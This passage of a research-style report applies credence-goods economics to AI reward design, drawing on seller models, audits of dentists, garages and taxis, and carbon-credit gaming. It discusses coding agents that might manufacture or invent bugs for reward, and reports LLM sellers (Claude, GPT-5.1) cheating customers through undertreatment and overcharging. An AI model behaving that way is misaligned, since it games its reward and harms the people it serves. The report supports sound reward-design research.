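With equal margins, the seller has nothing to gain from a wrong diagnosis. Honest treatment also creates the most value, with a combined gain of 6 instead of 4 or 3.

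Sellers have a reason to choose such prices themselves. If a seller who charges 3 and 8 switches to 5 and 9, both margins become 3. The customer now pays 7 on average for something worth 10, so the customer and the seller each gain 3 instead of 2. They share the money once spent on unnecessary work. Competition then pushes the margins down, in theory to zero.

This reasoning depends on customers working out a seller's incentives from the price list. To do that, they have to know what each treatment costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. In reward design, the developer sets the rewards directly, so customers don't need to infer the incentives, but the developer still has to know how much effort each kind of repair takes.

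The result also depends on the assumption that sellers choose honest treatment when dishonest treatment would earn them the same. Dulleck and Kerschbamer defend this assumption by noting that a slight feeling of guilt would have the same effect. Such guilt is plausible in a mechanic but much less so in a training algorithm.

If a garage has more work than it can handle, honesty requires equal profit per hour rather than per job, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's interpretation of a 1997 model by Winand Emons. The rewards for the earlier agent with a full queue of tickets don't meet this condition, because it earned as much for fixing its own bugs as for much slower work. Many garages charge a uniform hourly rate for standard job times, which the two economists suggest may be a real case of equal margins.

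### One price for every repair

Now suppose the seller has to solve the problem, but the customer can't tell which treatment the seller used. A seller with two prices would always charge the higher one, so customers consider only that one, and the theory predicts a single price. At a price of 5, the seller earns 3 on a minor problem and loses 1 on a major one, for an average profit of 1. Overtreating a minor problem would cost the seller 4 more and bring in no extra revenue, so the seller does the least work that solves the problem.

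If liability and verifiability both hold, treatment can be honest even when the expensive treatment has the smaller margin. Prices of 4 and 7, which led to undertreatment in the table above, now produce honest treatment. Liability rules out undertreatment, and overtreatment would reduce the seller's profit by 1. This makes honest treatment more reliable than it is under equal margins, because the seller earns strictly more from it than from overtreatment.

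When neither rule applies, the seller always gives the cheap treatment, which leaves half of customers' problems unsolved, and charges the higher price. Customers expect this and will pay only about 3, so they gain 2 on average.

The single price works only if the seller sets it before making the diagnosis. In *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which sellers had to solve the problem but named their price after the diagnosis. About 60% of sellers who saw a mild case exaggerated it, and customers accepted about 80% of the high-price offers. A reward formula is safer in this respect because the developer writes it before the agent sees the task.

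The other two assumptions also matter. If customers can cheaply get a second opinion, a rival can offer the minor repair alone for less than 5. Customers with minor problems then leave, and the single price no longer covers the cost of treating the rest. If customers differ in their risk of a major problem, a seller without rivals may diagnose low-risk customers honestly and always sell the expensive treatment to the others.

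### What if the seller can cause the problem?

In all of these results, the customer's problem arises by chance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe this step as "a random move of nature", and later models keep it. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023), nature draws the type of problem from a known distribution, and Vranceanu and colleagues assigned mild and severe problems at random. An agent that manufactures a defect, however, chooses the problem itself.

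Overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging don't cover sellers who cause the problem they fix. If a mechanic wrecks an engine and then replaces it, the new engine is necessary and solves the problem, and the bill matches the work. Liability and verifiability both hold, and a customer who asks to see the old engine will find that it is broken.

The following extension of the model is this report's own. After finding a minor problem, the seller can turn it into a major one at a cost k, which covers the effort and any expected penalty. If customers can verify the treatment, causing this damage earns more than honest treatment when

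**margin on the expensive treatment − margin on the cheap treatment > k**

At prices of 3 and 8, the difference is 1. But if customers can't tell whether the expensive treatment was needed, the seller can overtreat a minor problem and earn the same margin of 2 without the cost k.

Sellers therefore have more reason to cause damage when someone checks that the problem was really major. Coding agents often face such a check, because a test can confirm that a bug exists before the repair and is gone afterwards. The test helps against invented bugs, but if the agent still earns more for bigger repairs, creating a real bug may be the best remaining way to get that reward.

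Both standard solutions still work after this first change to the model. With equal margins, a seller who makes a minor problem worse gains nothing and loses k. With a single price of 5, the seller loses k plus another 4, because the repair now costs 6 instead of 2.

They do less well if the seller can damage something that was working. In the standard model every customer arrives with a problem, so this can't happen. Suppose some drivers bring in a sound car for a routine check and can confirm that any fault the mechanic reports is real. The table shows the mechanic's profit for each condition the car could be in when the repair starts.

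| What the customer pays | Nothing wrong | Minor problem | Major problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for the cheap repair, 8 for the expensive one | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 for the cheap repair, 7 for the expensive one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 for any repair | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 for the inspection, plus repairs at cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 per visit, whatever is wrong | 5 | 3 | −1 |

The seller gains by damaging the car if the damage raises profit by more than k. Equal margins still give the seller no reason to turn a minor problem into a major one, but they give a reason to create a minor problem in a sound car. The single price per repair gives a stronger reason to create one.

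The size of this incentive depends on competition. If rivals force margins down to zero, the seller gains nothing by breaking a sound car. If the seller has no rivals and diagnosis costs the customer nothing, the seller could charge 8 and 12 in this example and would earn 6 on every repair. A broken car would then be worth 6 more to the seller than a sound one.

The payment schemes in the last two rows of the table remove the incentive because the seller also earns money when nothing is wrong. With an inspection fee and repairs at cost, a driver still pays 3 in total for a minor problem and 7 for a major one, as with equal margins. The only difference is that the seller also earns 1 for reporting that the car is fine. With a flat fee per visit, damaging the car reduces the seller's profit.

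The chart-drawing model that spoiled its first drafts was like a mechanic who earns nothing from a sound car. Its fixed bonus was equivalent to an equal margin on every repair, but a perfect first version earned no bonus. Equalizing the rewards for different repairs isn't enough if the agent earns less when there is nothing to repair. A reward for the first attempt serves the same purpose as the inspection fee.

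### Who can prevent the fault?

In some credence-goods models, a person's behaviour can affect the fault, but in the closest ones that person is the customer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a 1995 model by Curtis Taylor in which a durable good, such as a car, passes from health to disease and then to permanent failure unless someone treats it. The owner can't tell health from disease, but an expert can. The owner can pay for maintenance, which makes later treatment cheaper.

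A fixed price keeps the expert honest but works badly here, because the owner pays the same however expensive the treatment turns out to be and so has little reason to look after the car. Taylor proposes that experts set the price only after seeing how well the owner has maintained the car, or that the two sign a contract covering several periods.

A coding agent that looks after a codebase does both the maintenance and the repairs. If it earns a fixed amount for each period in which the software works, and repairs take effort, it has a reason to prevent faults and to fix them with as little effort as possible. The conflict in Taylor's model arises because one party maintains the car and another repairs it.

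In *Why prevent when it does not pay?*, Gottschalk (2019) studies prevention in health care, where patients decide how much to do but can't tell whether the preventive treatment they receive is excessive. Gottschalk considers overtreatment as a possible reason why some patients do less to prevent illness than others.

In other models, the expert controls how much effort goes into the diagnosis. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss the case where a good diagnosis takes effort that the customer can't observe, so a lazy expert may choose the wrong treatment. This resembles an agent that lets a fault through because it didn't look carefully, but a careless diagnosis misjudges a problem that already exists.

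### Language models as sellers

Two studies have put language models into this market, using the costs and values of the worked example. In each market, four sellers compete for four customers, who can also stay away and keep 1.6. The models learn the rules from a prompt and answer questions that test their understanding. Their instructions call the two roles Player A and Player B.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) first simulated markets in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every customer and seller, running 40 markets for each of 12 combinations of market rule and seller's objective. All the customers approached a seller when the rules included liability, and none did otherwise. Sellers cheated when told to maximise their own payoff and when given no objective.

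Erlei then compared human and AI sellers, both with human customers. In the all-human markets, about 300 people played sellers and another 300 played customers. At least 200 customers faced each version of the AI seller, which was told to maximise its own payoff. The table shows how much of the highest possible income each market achieved.

| Rule | Human sellers | Claude | Claude shown data from human markets |
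|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61% | 37% | 38% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | 43% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | 83% |

Human sellers were more honest than the theory predicts. Only 15–20% chose to overcharge, even though it would have earned them more, and about 30% intended to cheat at least one customer. Claude almost always did what a selfish seller would do. Without either rule, 66% of customers approached human sellers, compared with 44–50% for Claude, but this difference disappeared under liability.

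With verifiability, Claude set equal margins after seeing data from the human markets. It charged 4 and 8, a margin of 2 on each treatment, and attracted 67% of customers, about as many as human sellers did. It then gave all of them the cheap treatment, whether or not that would solve their problem. Claude had nothing to gain by this, and the model assumes that sellers are honest when both treatments earn them the same margin.

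Erlei also let human sellers delegate their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. Many chose to maximise the combined payoff of seller and customer. With neither rule in force, 80% of customers approached a seller when they could see the chosen objective, compared with 66% when they couldn't. The market achieved 74% of its possible income when the objective was visible and 52% when it was hidden. Showing customers the objective therefore achieved part of what liability did, but customers had to be able to trust the AI to follow it.

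### Repeated markets

Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for all the sellers and customers in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. They ran 600 single-round markets, 50 for each of 12 conditions, and then a longer version with 15 markets of 16 rounds for each condition.

In the single-round markets with verifiability, AI customers didn't seem to consider margins. Sellers with no stated objective charged 4 and 7 on average, which rewards undertreatment, and every customer bought from them. At those prices, a customer gains an average of 1 from an undertreating seller, less than the 1.6 from staying away. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9, which gives equal margins and would leave the customer with 3 if they were honest. No customer bought from them. The customers were right to stay away, because these sellers also intended to cheat.

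Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers joined the market, but most sellers didn't become honest. The next table shows undertreatment rates. The human figures come from Dulleck and colleagues' earlier laboratory experiment, and the last four columns show GPT-5.1 with different objectives.

| Market | Humans | None stated | Own payoff | Fairness | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
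| Neither rule, anonymous sellers | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| Neither rule, identifiable sellers | 64% | 86.7% | 100% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Verifiability, anonymous sellers | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Verifiability, identifiable sellers | 36% | 99.4% | 100% | 2.3% | 12.5% |

Among humans, undertreatment became less common when customers could verify the treatment or recognise a seller who had cheated them before. GPT-5.1's behaviour depended far more on one sentence about its objective than on either condition. This suggests that market-style rules may not be enough to discipline an AI agent, at least if its objective rewards cheating.

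The honest sellers that maximised the combined payoff often charged so little that they lost money, so a real business couldn't run them for long without a subsidy. This matters less in training, where the developer can give as much reward as it likes.

Neither study trained a model for the role. Erlei calls some versions of Claude "trained", but this means only that the prompt contained 300 rows of data from earlier markets. In the markets where AI models played every role, the prompts also told them to pretend to be participants and find a strategy, so the cheating there may partly reflect how they play games. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude also undertreated and overcharged human customers when its prompt said that its choices would affect real people's earnings. Sellers also couldn't damage anything in these studies, because chance determined every problem.

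Equal margins would work differently in reinforcement learning. If the right treatment and the cheap one earn the same reward, the update favours neither, and the model may keep whatever habit it started with. For Claude in Erlei's market, that habit would have been undertreatment. A developer should therefore reward honest work slightly more than the alternatives.

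## How often do repairers and dentists recommend work that is not needed?

Participants playing sellers in Erlei's experiment cheated less often than the theory predicts. Outside an experiment, sellers also have reputations to protect, and they can make honest mistakes about what a customer needs. Economists measure how often these sellers recommend unnecessary work through *audit studies*, in which a researcher poses as a customer with a car, computer or tooth whose condition the researcher already knows.

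A garage's invoices show which repairs it did, but not which ones the cars needed. Researchers can find out with an audit, in which they plant a simple fault or choose a case that needs no treatment. They then know that any extra work the seller recommends is unneeded, and they can tell when the seller misses a planted fault. They follow a script so that every seller deals with nearly the same customer. They can also change one detail, such as a remark about insurance, on a randomly chosen half of the visits. If the bills for the two halves differ by more than chance would explain, that detail caused the difference.

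### One patient and 180 dentists

For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) looked for a patient with decay that a dentist might want to fill but shouldn't. After sending more than 6,000 emails, they chose a man in his twenties with a small patch of decay between two teeth that hadn't gone deeper than the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines, a dentist should leave such a patch alone and check it again a year later. Four dentists who helped with the study examined him separately, and all agreed that he needed no treatment.

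In 2016 a test patient went for a check-up with 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich and showed each the same X-ray. Fifty dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. They each proposed one to six fillings, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550). Together they recommended filling at least 13 different teeth.

With 180 visits, chance could move the 28% by six or seven points either way. The 28% is the share of dentists who would treat a patient who needs nothing. The share of recommended fillings that are unnecessary could be much higher or lower, depending on how many patients need one. If dentists treat every patient who needs a filling, and half of all patients need one, about 22% of recommended fillings are unnecessary. If only one patient in ten needs one, more than 70% are unnecessary.

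### Forty garages and a loose cable

The economist Henry Schneider, in a study published in 2012, took a used Subaru to 40 garages. Before each visit he loosened the battery cable and drained some of the coolant. He told the mechanics that the car had failed to start a few times, and he asked for a thorough inspection. Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) gives the results:

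| What the garage did | Garages out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Found the loose battery cable | 27 |
| Mentioned the low coolant | 11 |
| Recommended costly repairs that the car didn't need | 10 |

Missed faults were much more common than unneeded repairs. Thirteen garages missed the cable fault, even though Schneider had described the trouble it caused. Twenty-nine did not mention the low coolant, which can ruin an engine.

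Other accounts of the same study give figures that look different. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. That is a share of repairs, while the 10 in the table is a number of garages, and a garage can recommend several repairs or none. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, cite the study for an undertreatment rate of around 75%, which is close to the share of garages that didn't mention the coolant (72.5%).

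The main doubt about Schneider's result is whether the ten garages were dishonest. The repairs they recommended included a new battery and starter motor. A mechanic who overlooked the loose cable could honestly suspect either part, since a fault in either can stop a car from starting. If most of the ten garages were among the thirteen that missed the cable, incompetence would explain their advice quite well. A garage that found the cable and still recommended replacing the starter motor would be much harder to excuse.

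### When someone else pays

In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (2016), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers to repair shops in Austria. Half of their undercover customers mentioned that insurance would cover the bill. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), the average bill was about €70 without insurance and €130 with it. One in six shops charged insured customers for work that the computer didn't need. Shops also billed insured customers for 30 more minutes of labour on average.

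A few shops recommended replacing the whole computer, about equally often with and without insurance, which fits the idea that some technicians are bad at diagnosis. Incompetence can't explain the difference in price, though, because a technician's skill doesn't depend on who pays. When the researchers surveyed repair shops, the main explanation was that insured customers care less about the cost.

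The study covered only 61 shops in one country, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The shops could also have actually worked some of the extra time they billed, since a shop that expects the insurer to pay may check the computer more thoroughly. But Kerschbamer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to unneeded parts and overcharging for working time.

In *Second-degree moral hazard in a real-world credence goods market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) report a similar experiment with taxis in Athens. They sent four assistants on 256 rides. All four told the driver that they weren't from Athens and asked for a receipt. On half of the rides, they added that they needed it for their employer to reimburse them. The four travelled the same route a minute or two apart, so traffic and weather were nearly the same. Each carried a satellite logger, and the researchers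 later used its data to work out the correct fare.

Passengers who mentioned their employer were about 13% more likely to pay too much. Drivers usually overcharged by inventing surcharges or applying the wrong tariff. In the published version (2017), the amount of overcharging also rose, according to the University of Cologne, where Sutter worked.

Detours were no more common when the employer paid. One likely reason is that an employer refunds the fare but not the time lost on a longer route, so passengers may still object. A detour also uses the driver's time and fuel, while a false surcharge does not.

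Insurance can still do more good than harm. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets*, ran a laboratory market with 576 people. Sellers gave insured customers the right treatment less often and spent less on diagnosing them when they could choose how accurate the diagnosis would be. But insured customers were more willing to seek treatment, and this outweighed the loss.

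### What the customer seems to know

In an earlier Athens experiment, described in Kerschbamer and Sutter's (2017) survey of the field, researchers varied how much the passenger seemed to know. They took 348 rides in groups of three. One passenger acted like a local, another said in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English, so the driver could assume that this passenger didn't know the Greek fare system either.

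Drivers took longer detours with the two passengers who were new to the city than with the local, and the detours for those two did not differ significantly. But drivers overcharged the foreign passenger, who spoke English, on 23% of rides and the Greek speakers on 6%. So drivers cheated on whatever the passenger seemed not to know, whether that was the route or the tariff. Even so, on 77% of rides with the foreign passenger they did not overcharge, although they were unlikely to see that passenger again.

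The figures for detours are less certain than those for overcharging. The researchers compared each ride with the shortest in its group of three, so ordinary variation between drivers also counts as a detour. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour. Ordinary variation may partly explain that figure, but it can't explain why locals got shorter routes.

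Currie and colleagues ran a similar test in medicine in two studies (2011 and 2014, summarised by Gottschalk and colleagues), sending students to Chinese hospitals to describe identical flu-like symptoms. Doctors there received a share of the money when a patient bought the prescribed drugs at the hospital pharmacy. They prescribed antibiotics, which don't work against flu, on 64% of visits. When the student signalled that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics, the rate fell to 39%.

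That drop of 25 points could have explanations other than cheating. Some doctors may have believed that patients expect antibiotics, and the remark would have corrected that belief. Others may have prescribed antibiotics as a precaution, since they had little information beyond what the student told them.

Another Chinese study, by Lu (2014), gives clearer evidence of a financial motive. Lu varied whether patients had insurance and whether they planned to buy the drugs at the hospital. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients, but only when the patients planned to buy at the hospital, which would give the doctors a share of the price. If the doctors had just thought that insured patients wanted better drugs, they would have prescribed better drugs in both cases.

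Knowledge helped much less at the dentist's. On half of the visits, the patient in Zurich said he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was still waiting for an answer. He also wore an expensive suit and watch on some visits, and cheap clothes and an old backpack on others. The table shows how many dentists recommended a filling.

| | Ordinary visit | X-ray also sent to the website |
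|---|---|---|
| Cheap clothes | 17 of 45 (38%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Expensive clothes | 9 of 45 (20%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |

Overall, mentioning the website made almost no difference (27% against 29%). A patient who knows that antibiotics don't cure flu can apply this to any case of flu, but whether a tooth needs a filling depends on the tooth. A dentist may also feel able to defend a filling whatever the website says. The patient who mentioned the website seems to have paid for unnecessary diagnostic items more often (on 18 of 90 visits, compared with 9 of 90), though the difference could be due to chance.

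On ordinary visits, dentists recommended fillings almost twice as often to the patient in poorer-looking clothes. This effect is harder to explain, since dentists might be expected to sell more to a patient who looks rich. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest, among other reasons, that dentists may identify more with patients like themselves or may see a well-dressed patient as better informed. The difference amounts to only eight dentists, so it is weak evidence.

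Prices can also depend on how much a caller seems to know. Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, in *Repairing the Damage*, had people phone garages and found that garages quoted more when the caller mentioned a higher expected price. Garages also quoted women higher prices than men when callers signalled that they knew nothing about the market. These differences are only in price, so they don't show that garages sold unneeded work.

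The newest audits also focus on price. *Field Experiments in Credence Goods*, registered in 2023, planned to measure what shops charge to repair a mobile phone. In *Electronics Repair Study* (Kerschbamer et al., 2026), some undercover customers tell the shop which repair they need, and others say they have no idea what is wrong. The difference in final price between the two groups is the markup for seeming ignorant, which the researchers plan to compare between countries. Fieldwork was due to end on 13 November 2026. This design should measure the markup more directly than the earlier audits did, but a price difference alone can't show whether the shop did extra work or charged more for the same work.

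### How busy the seller is

When the patient in Zurich phoned each dentist, he noted the earliest appointment available. Dentists who later recommended a filling could see him after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. The chance of a dentist recommending an unneeded filling was about one percentage point lower for each extra day of waiting.

The dentist's price level made no significant difference to how often unneeded fillings were recommended. Gottschalk and colleagues argue that this is to be expected when dentists have free time, because any filling that makes a profit, however small, is financially worth doing if the chair would otherwise be empty. The number of other dentists nearby made no significant difference either, and it was a poor guide to how busy a dentist was.

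The same reasoning applies to the coding agent that is rewarded for closing tickets. When its queue is empty, any bug that becomes a rewarded ticket adds to its total reward, even if the bug is slow to fix.

However, the researchers couldn't assign waiting times at random as they did the clothes. Dentists with worse judgement may have more free appointments because patients avoid them. Patients can't easily see that a filling was unnecessary, but they may notice other signs of poor quality.

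Two more patterns fit a financial motive, although neither is conclusive. Dentists who owned their practice were about 16 percentage points more likely to recommend a filling, but the difference was only weakly significant. Owners keep the profit, while many employed dentists earn a fixed income. Dentists who displayed their price level, as Swiss rules require, were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. Displaying a price doesn't in itself make a filling less profitable, so these dentists may just follow rules in general, including the treatment guidelines.

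Schneider presented himself at some garages as a one-time customer and at others as someone who might come back, but this made no significant difference to how they treated him.

### Fraud or incompetence?

A single rate, such as 28% of dentists or 10 of 40 garages, includes both dishonest and incompetent advice. Comparing groups within an audit helps separate the two. A driver who can't work the taximeter should overcharge Greeks and foreigners equally often, so incompetence can't explain why the rates were 6% for Greeks and 23% for foreigners. The gap probably underestimates fraud, since some drivers may have cheated Greeks too.

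Schneider's missed faults suggest carelessness more than dishonesty. A garage can charge for topping up coolant, so a mechanic who overlooks the low level loses an easy sale. A mechanic could notice it and say nothing, hoping to replace the engine later, which would be creating a defect by omission. But this would be a poor plan with a new customer, who might take the broken car elsewhere. It is much more likely that most of the 29 garages didn't check the coolant.

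In a large study in India, Das and colleagues (2016) sent providers test patients with the symptoms of one of three diseases. According to a summary by Gottschalk and colleagues, 70% of providers gave some unnecessary treatment, and the problem was widespread in both public and private practices. Doctors in public clinics usually gain less from selling extra treatment, which suggests that profit was only part of the cause.

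It is harder to tell whether the dentists were mistaken or dishonest. The four dentists who helped with the study thought the X-ray left hardly any room for error. Gottschalk and colleagues add that error alone wouldn't make dentists treat the same mouth differently when the patient changed his clothes, but they accept that they can't rule error out. The recommendations covered 13 different teeth, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a dentist who misreads an X-ray and one who invents a cavity could each pick almost any tooth.

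A seller can also overtreat out of caution. In a laboratory market run by Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 40% of customers had a major problem. In one version, the cheap treatment cost the seller 20 and sold for 60, while the expensive one cost 60 and sold for 100, so the margin was 40 on either. If the cheap treatment failed, the seller had to pay the customer 50.

If a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time indicates a minor problem, the problem still has a 22% chance of being major. Selling the cheap treatment therefore costs the seller an average of 11 in compensation, while selling the expensive one costs the seller nothing extra. A selfish seller will always choose the expensive treatment, but the cheap one is better overall because the expensive one costs 40 more to provide and prevents an average loss of only 33.

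Equal profit margins on every treatment make honest advice worthwhile in the standard theory, but they are not enough when the diagnosis is uncertain and the seller is penalized for missing a problem. In the experiment, sellers chose the right treatment less often when the diagnosis was less accurate. An AI agent that loses reward for every bug it misses, and can't be sure which bugs are real, would have a similar reason to make unnecessary repairs.

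Incompetence and dishonesty may also go together. Rasch and Waibel analysed tests of 124 German garages and found that garages were less likely to overcharge if they were more competent or more concerned about their reputation. However, only six garages overcharged, so these patterns rest on very few cases. The low number also contrasts with the studies in which cheating was common.

### Did anyone check for new damage?

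These audits measure how sellers respond to a condition the researcher has chosen. They provide very little evidence about whether sellers cause faults, because the researcher has already supplied the fault or made sure there isn't one. In most of the audits, the seller also had little chance to break anything. Each dentist in Zurich made a recommendation and billed the patient for the check-up without drilling his teeth, and taxi passengers don't hand over anything the driver could break.

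Gottschalk and colleagues had the reference dentists re-examine their patient after 30, 60, 120 and 180 visits, and a second X-ray after the study showed that the decay hadn't advanced. These checks were meant to confirm that all the dentists had seen the same problem. They could hardly have revealed damage by the dentists, who only looked at his teeth.

The computer shops had a better opportunity to cause new faults, since they actually repaired the machines. Kerschbamer and colleagues report results on parts, working time and price. A full inspection of each computer before and after the repair would have shown whether any shop had also caused a new fault.

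The best evidence of repairers doing new damage comes from a much older and less careful investigation. Riis and Patric, in *Repairmen May Gyp You*, reported on about 1,700 visits to repair shops across the United States for Reader's Digest. In their typewriter tests, published in book form in 1941, they loosened a nut, unhooked a wire or lifted the roller out of its groove. Each fault takes a few seconds to fix. Of 150 shops, 52 fixed the machine honestly, and 29 of those charged nothing. The other 98 overcharged, lied about the work or returned the machine in a worse state.

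The typewriters deteriorated so badly that the investigators had them restored nineteen times by manufacturers' branches or authorised dealers, and had to buy two more during the trip. A mechanic at one branch found that someone had damaged every adjusting nut with pliers. Riis and Patric blame the damage mostly on ignorance and clumsy work, which seems right because a shop gains little from damaging the typewriter of a customer who is about to leave town.

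Two of their cases look more deliberate. In Chicago, a watch repairer tightened the loose screw that was the watch's only fault, then loosened it again before handing the watch back. He said the watch needed cleaning and a new part, for $7.50. In New Rochelle, a shop told Patric that his typewriter might be "quite a job" and asked him to leave it until the next day. But a sheet of paper was still in the roller, with an even line of letters that the machine couldn't have typed when he brought it in. Patric concluded that the repairer had tightened the typewriter's loose screw, tested the machine and loosened the screw again.

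Both repairers had already fixed the problem, and by Patric's account they brought it back so that they could charge for fixing it. This fits the definition of a manufactured defect, even though the customer had come in with the same fault. Two cases in about 1,700 visits aren't enough to estimate a rate, especially since the investigators noticed one of them only because the repairer forgot to remove a sheet of paper. To measure how often this happens, an audit would have to record the item's condition before the visit, while the seller had it, and after the seller returned it.

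## Do people cause the problems they are paid to solve?

The best evidence that people create problems when solving them pays comes from chemical plants that earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas. The plants had to report how much of the gas they made, so researchers can compare periods when making more of it paid with periods when it didn't. Repairers left a much poorer record. Riis and Patric caught one because he left a sheet of paper in a typewriter. Hospitals that earn more when surgery goes wrong and bounties on rats and snakes also come up often in this debate.

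### A waste gas worth more than the product

Manufacturers use the gas HCFC-22 in refrigeration and as a raw material for Teflon. Making HCFC-22 always produces some HFC-23, a waste gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Plants in developing countries used to release all their HFC-23 into the air.

The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Governments and companies in richer countries bought the credits, each of which let them emit one more tonne. A plant that burned a tonne of HFC-23 could therefore earn 11,700 credits.

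Wara (2008), in *The CDM*, worked out what this meant for a plant whose waste gas amounted to 3% of its output, when a credit sold for €10:

| For each kilogram of HCFC-22 | € |
|---|---|
| Sale of the HCFC-22 | 1.60 |
| Credits (0.03 kg × 11,700 = 351 kg, or 0.351 credits) | 3.51 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | −0.09 |
| Total | 5.02 |

After the cost of destruction, the credits brought in €3.42 per kilogram of HCFC-22, more than twice the product's price. A plant that could make HCFC-22 for less than €3.42 per kilogram would have made a profit even if it had thrown the product away. China took 65% of the credit revenue in tax, which still left its plants about €1 per kilogram.

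A plant could earn more credits by making more HCFC-22 or by making it more wastefully. The waste rate depends partly on how operators run the process. DuPont had achieved a rate of 1.3% at its US plant, while plants in developing countries reported 2–4%. Without credits, a plant only loses money on waste, because waste uses up energy and materials. With credits at €10, each extra percentage point of waste earned the plant another €1.17 per kilogram of product and cost about 3 cents to destroy.

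The credit harmed the climate by letting a buyer emit a tonne in exchange for a reduction that wasn't real. The extra gas itself did no harm as long as the plant burned it.

### What plants did when the credits ran out

The regulators anticipated this problem and admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. They also limited how much output could earn credits each year, based on the plant's highest output in those years. They set the waste rate at the plant's lowest annual figure from the same period or 3%, whichever was lower.

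But a plant that raised its output before the limits took effect could earn more credits afterwards, like the weight-loss client who eats heavily before the first weigh-in. Wara found that output at the participating plants grew by about 50% over the baseline years, compared with the 33% analysts had predicted. This is only weak evidence of gaming, because demand for HCFC-22 was also rising, and Wara accepts that the public data can't separate the two motives. The plants' average waste rate of 2.99% could also suggest gaming because it was so close to the 3% limit, but regulators had chosen that limit because it was roughly the average for such plants.

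The later records are much more informative. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) analysed 163 monitoring reports from the registered plants. A plant that reached its annual credit limit before the year ended had no reason to make extra waste for the rest of that year.

Two plants went an entire reporting period without earning credits. In both, the waste rate fell well below its level in the periods that earned credits, and one plant got it down to 1.1%. A third plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit, then cut production or shut down until the first day of its next crediting year.

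Eleven plants also kept their waste rates at or just above the rate that earned the most credits per kilogram, although most plants' rates had varied far more before the scheme. It is very unlikely that so many would have settled there by chance.

These comparisons are stronger than the one with the baseline years because the plant and its equipment stay the same while its payment changes. Demand for refrigerant varies, but there is no reason for it to recover on the day a plant's crediting year begins.

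Not every plant responded to the incentive. Three let their waste rates drift above and below the limit, and two spent several years making less HCFC-22 than they could have earned credits for. Their managers may not have noticed the opportunity, or may not have wanted to take it.

Carbon Market Watch is a campaign group, and it published these figures to argue for stricter rules. But a journal article, *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), also found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. The article used data from the same registered projects, so it checks the analysis but isn't independent evidence. According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a UN panel confirmed that the crediting method had major loopholes, and the CDM's board suspended the method in 2010.

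### Russia removes the limits

A year later, two Russian projects in Joint Implementation, a similar scheme for countries that had their own emissions targets, provided something close to an experiment. Their two sites made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), which insulates electrical equipment and has about twice the warming effect of HFC-23. At first, both projects used the CDM's limits to calculate their credits. In June 2011 they dropped the limits and backdated the change to January 2010. An accredited auditor accepted the new method.

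According to *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), the two projects reported abrupt increases in waste gas from the second quarter of 2011, to levels never before seen at either site. A third project, which never had limits, also reported far more waste than in the past. The paper draws on an analysis that two of its authors published in *Nature Climate Change*.

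Most of the increase came from a higher waste rate, not higher output, so rising demand for the products can't explain it. At one site, waste SF6 was 2% of useful output before it could earn credits. It then reached 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the projects received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of all the credits they received for periods without limits. At the mid-2011 price of just over €10, the excess would have been worth about €300 million, although the price later fell below €1.

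Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that the plants made more waste gas in order to destroy it, which would be a manufactured defect. But their report contains signs that the monitoring data were unreliable. The two projects that had dropped the limits sometimes reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated. The two SF6 projects claimed to destroy 93 to 199 tonnes of the gas a year, while Russia's national inventory had put the country's SF6 emissions at only 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects began. Some of the gas may therefore never have existed, which would make it an invented defect. Either explanation fits the sudden rise in credits.

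Reported waste rose at all four production units when it began to earn more credits. That timing makes an accident very unlikely, but it doesn't prove intent. Kollmuss said the researchers "can not prove the fraud", according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. The companies did not respond to questions from the journal Nature.

### Did the credits do more harm than good?

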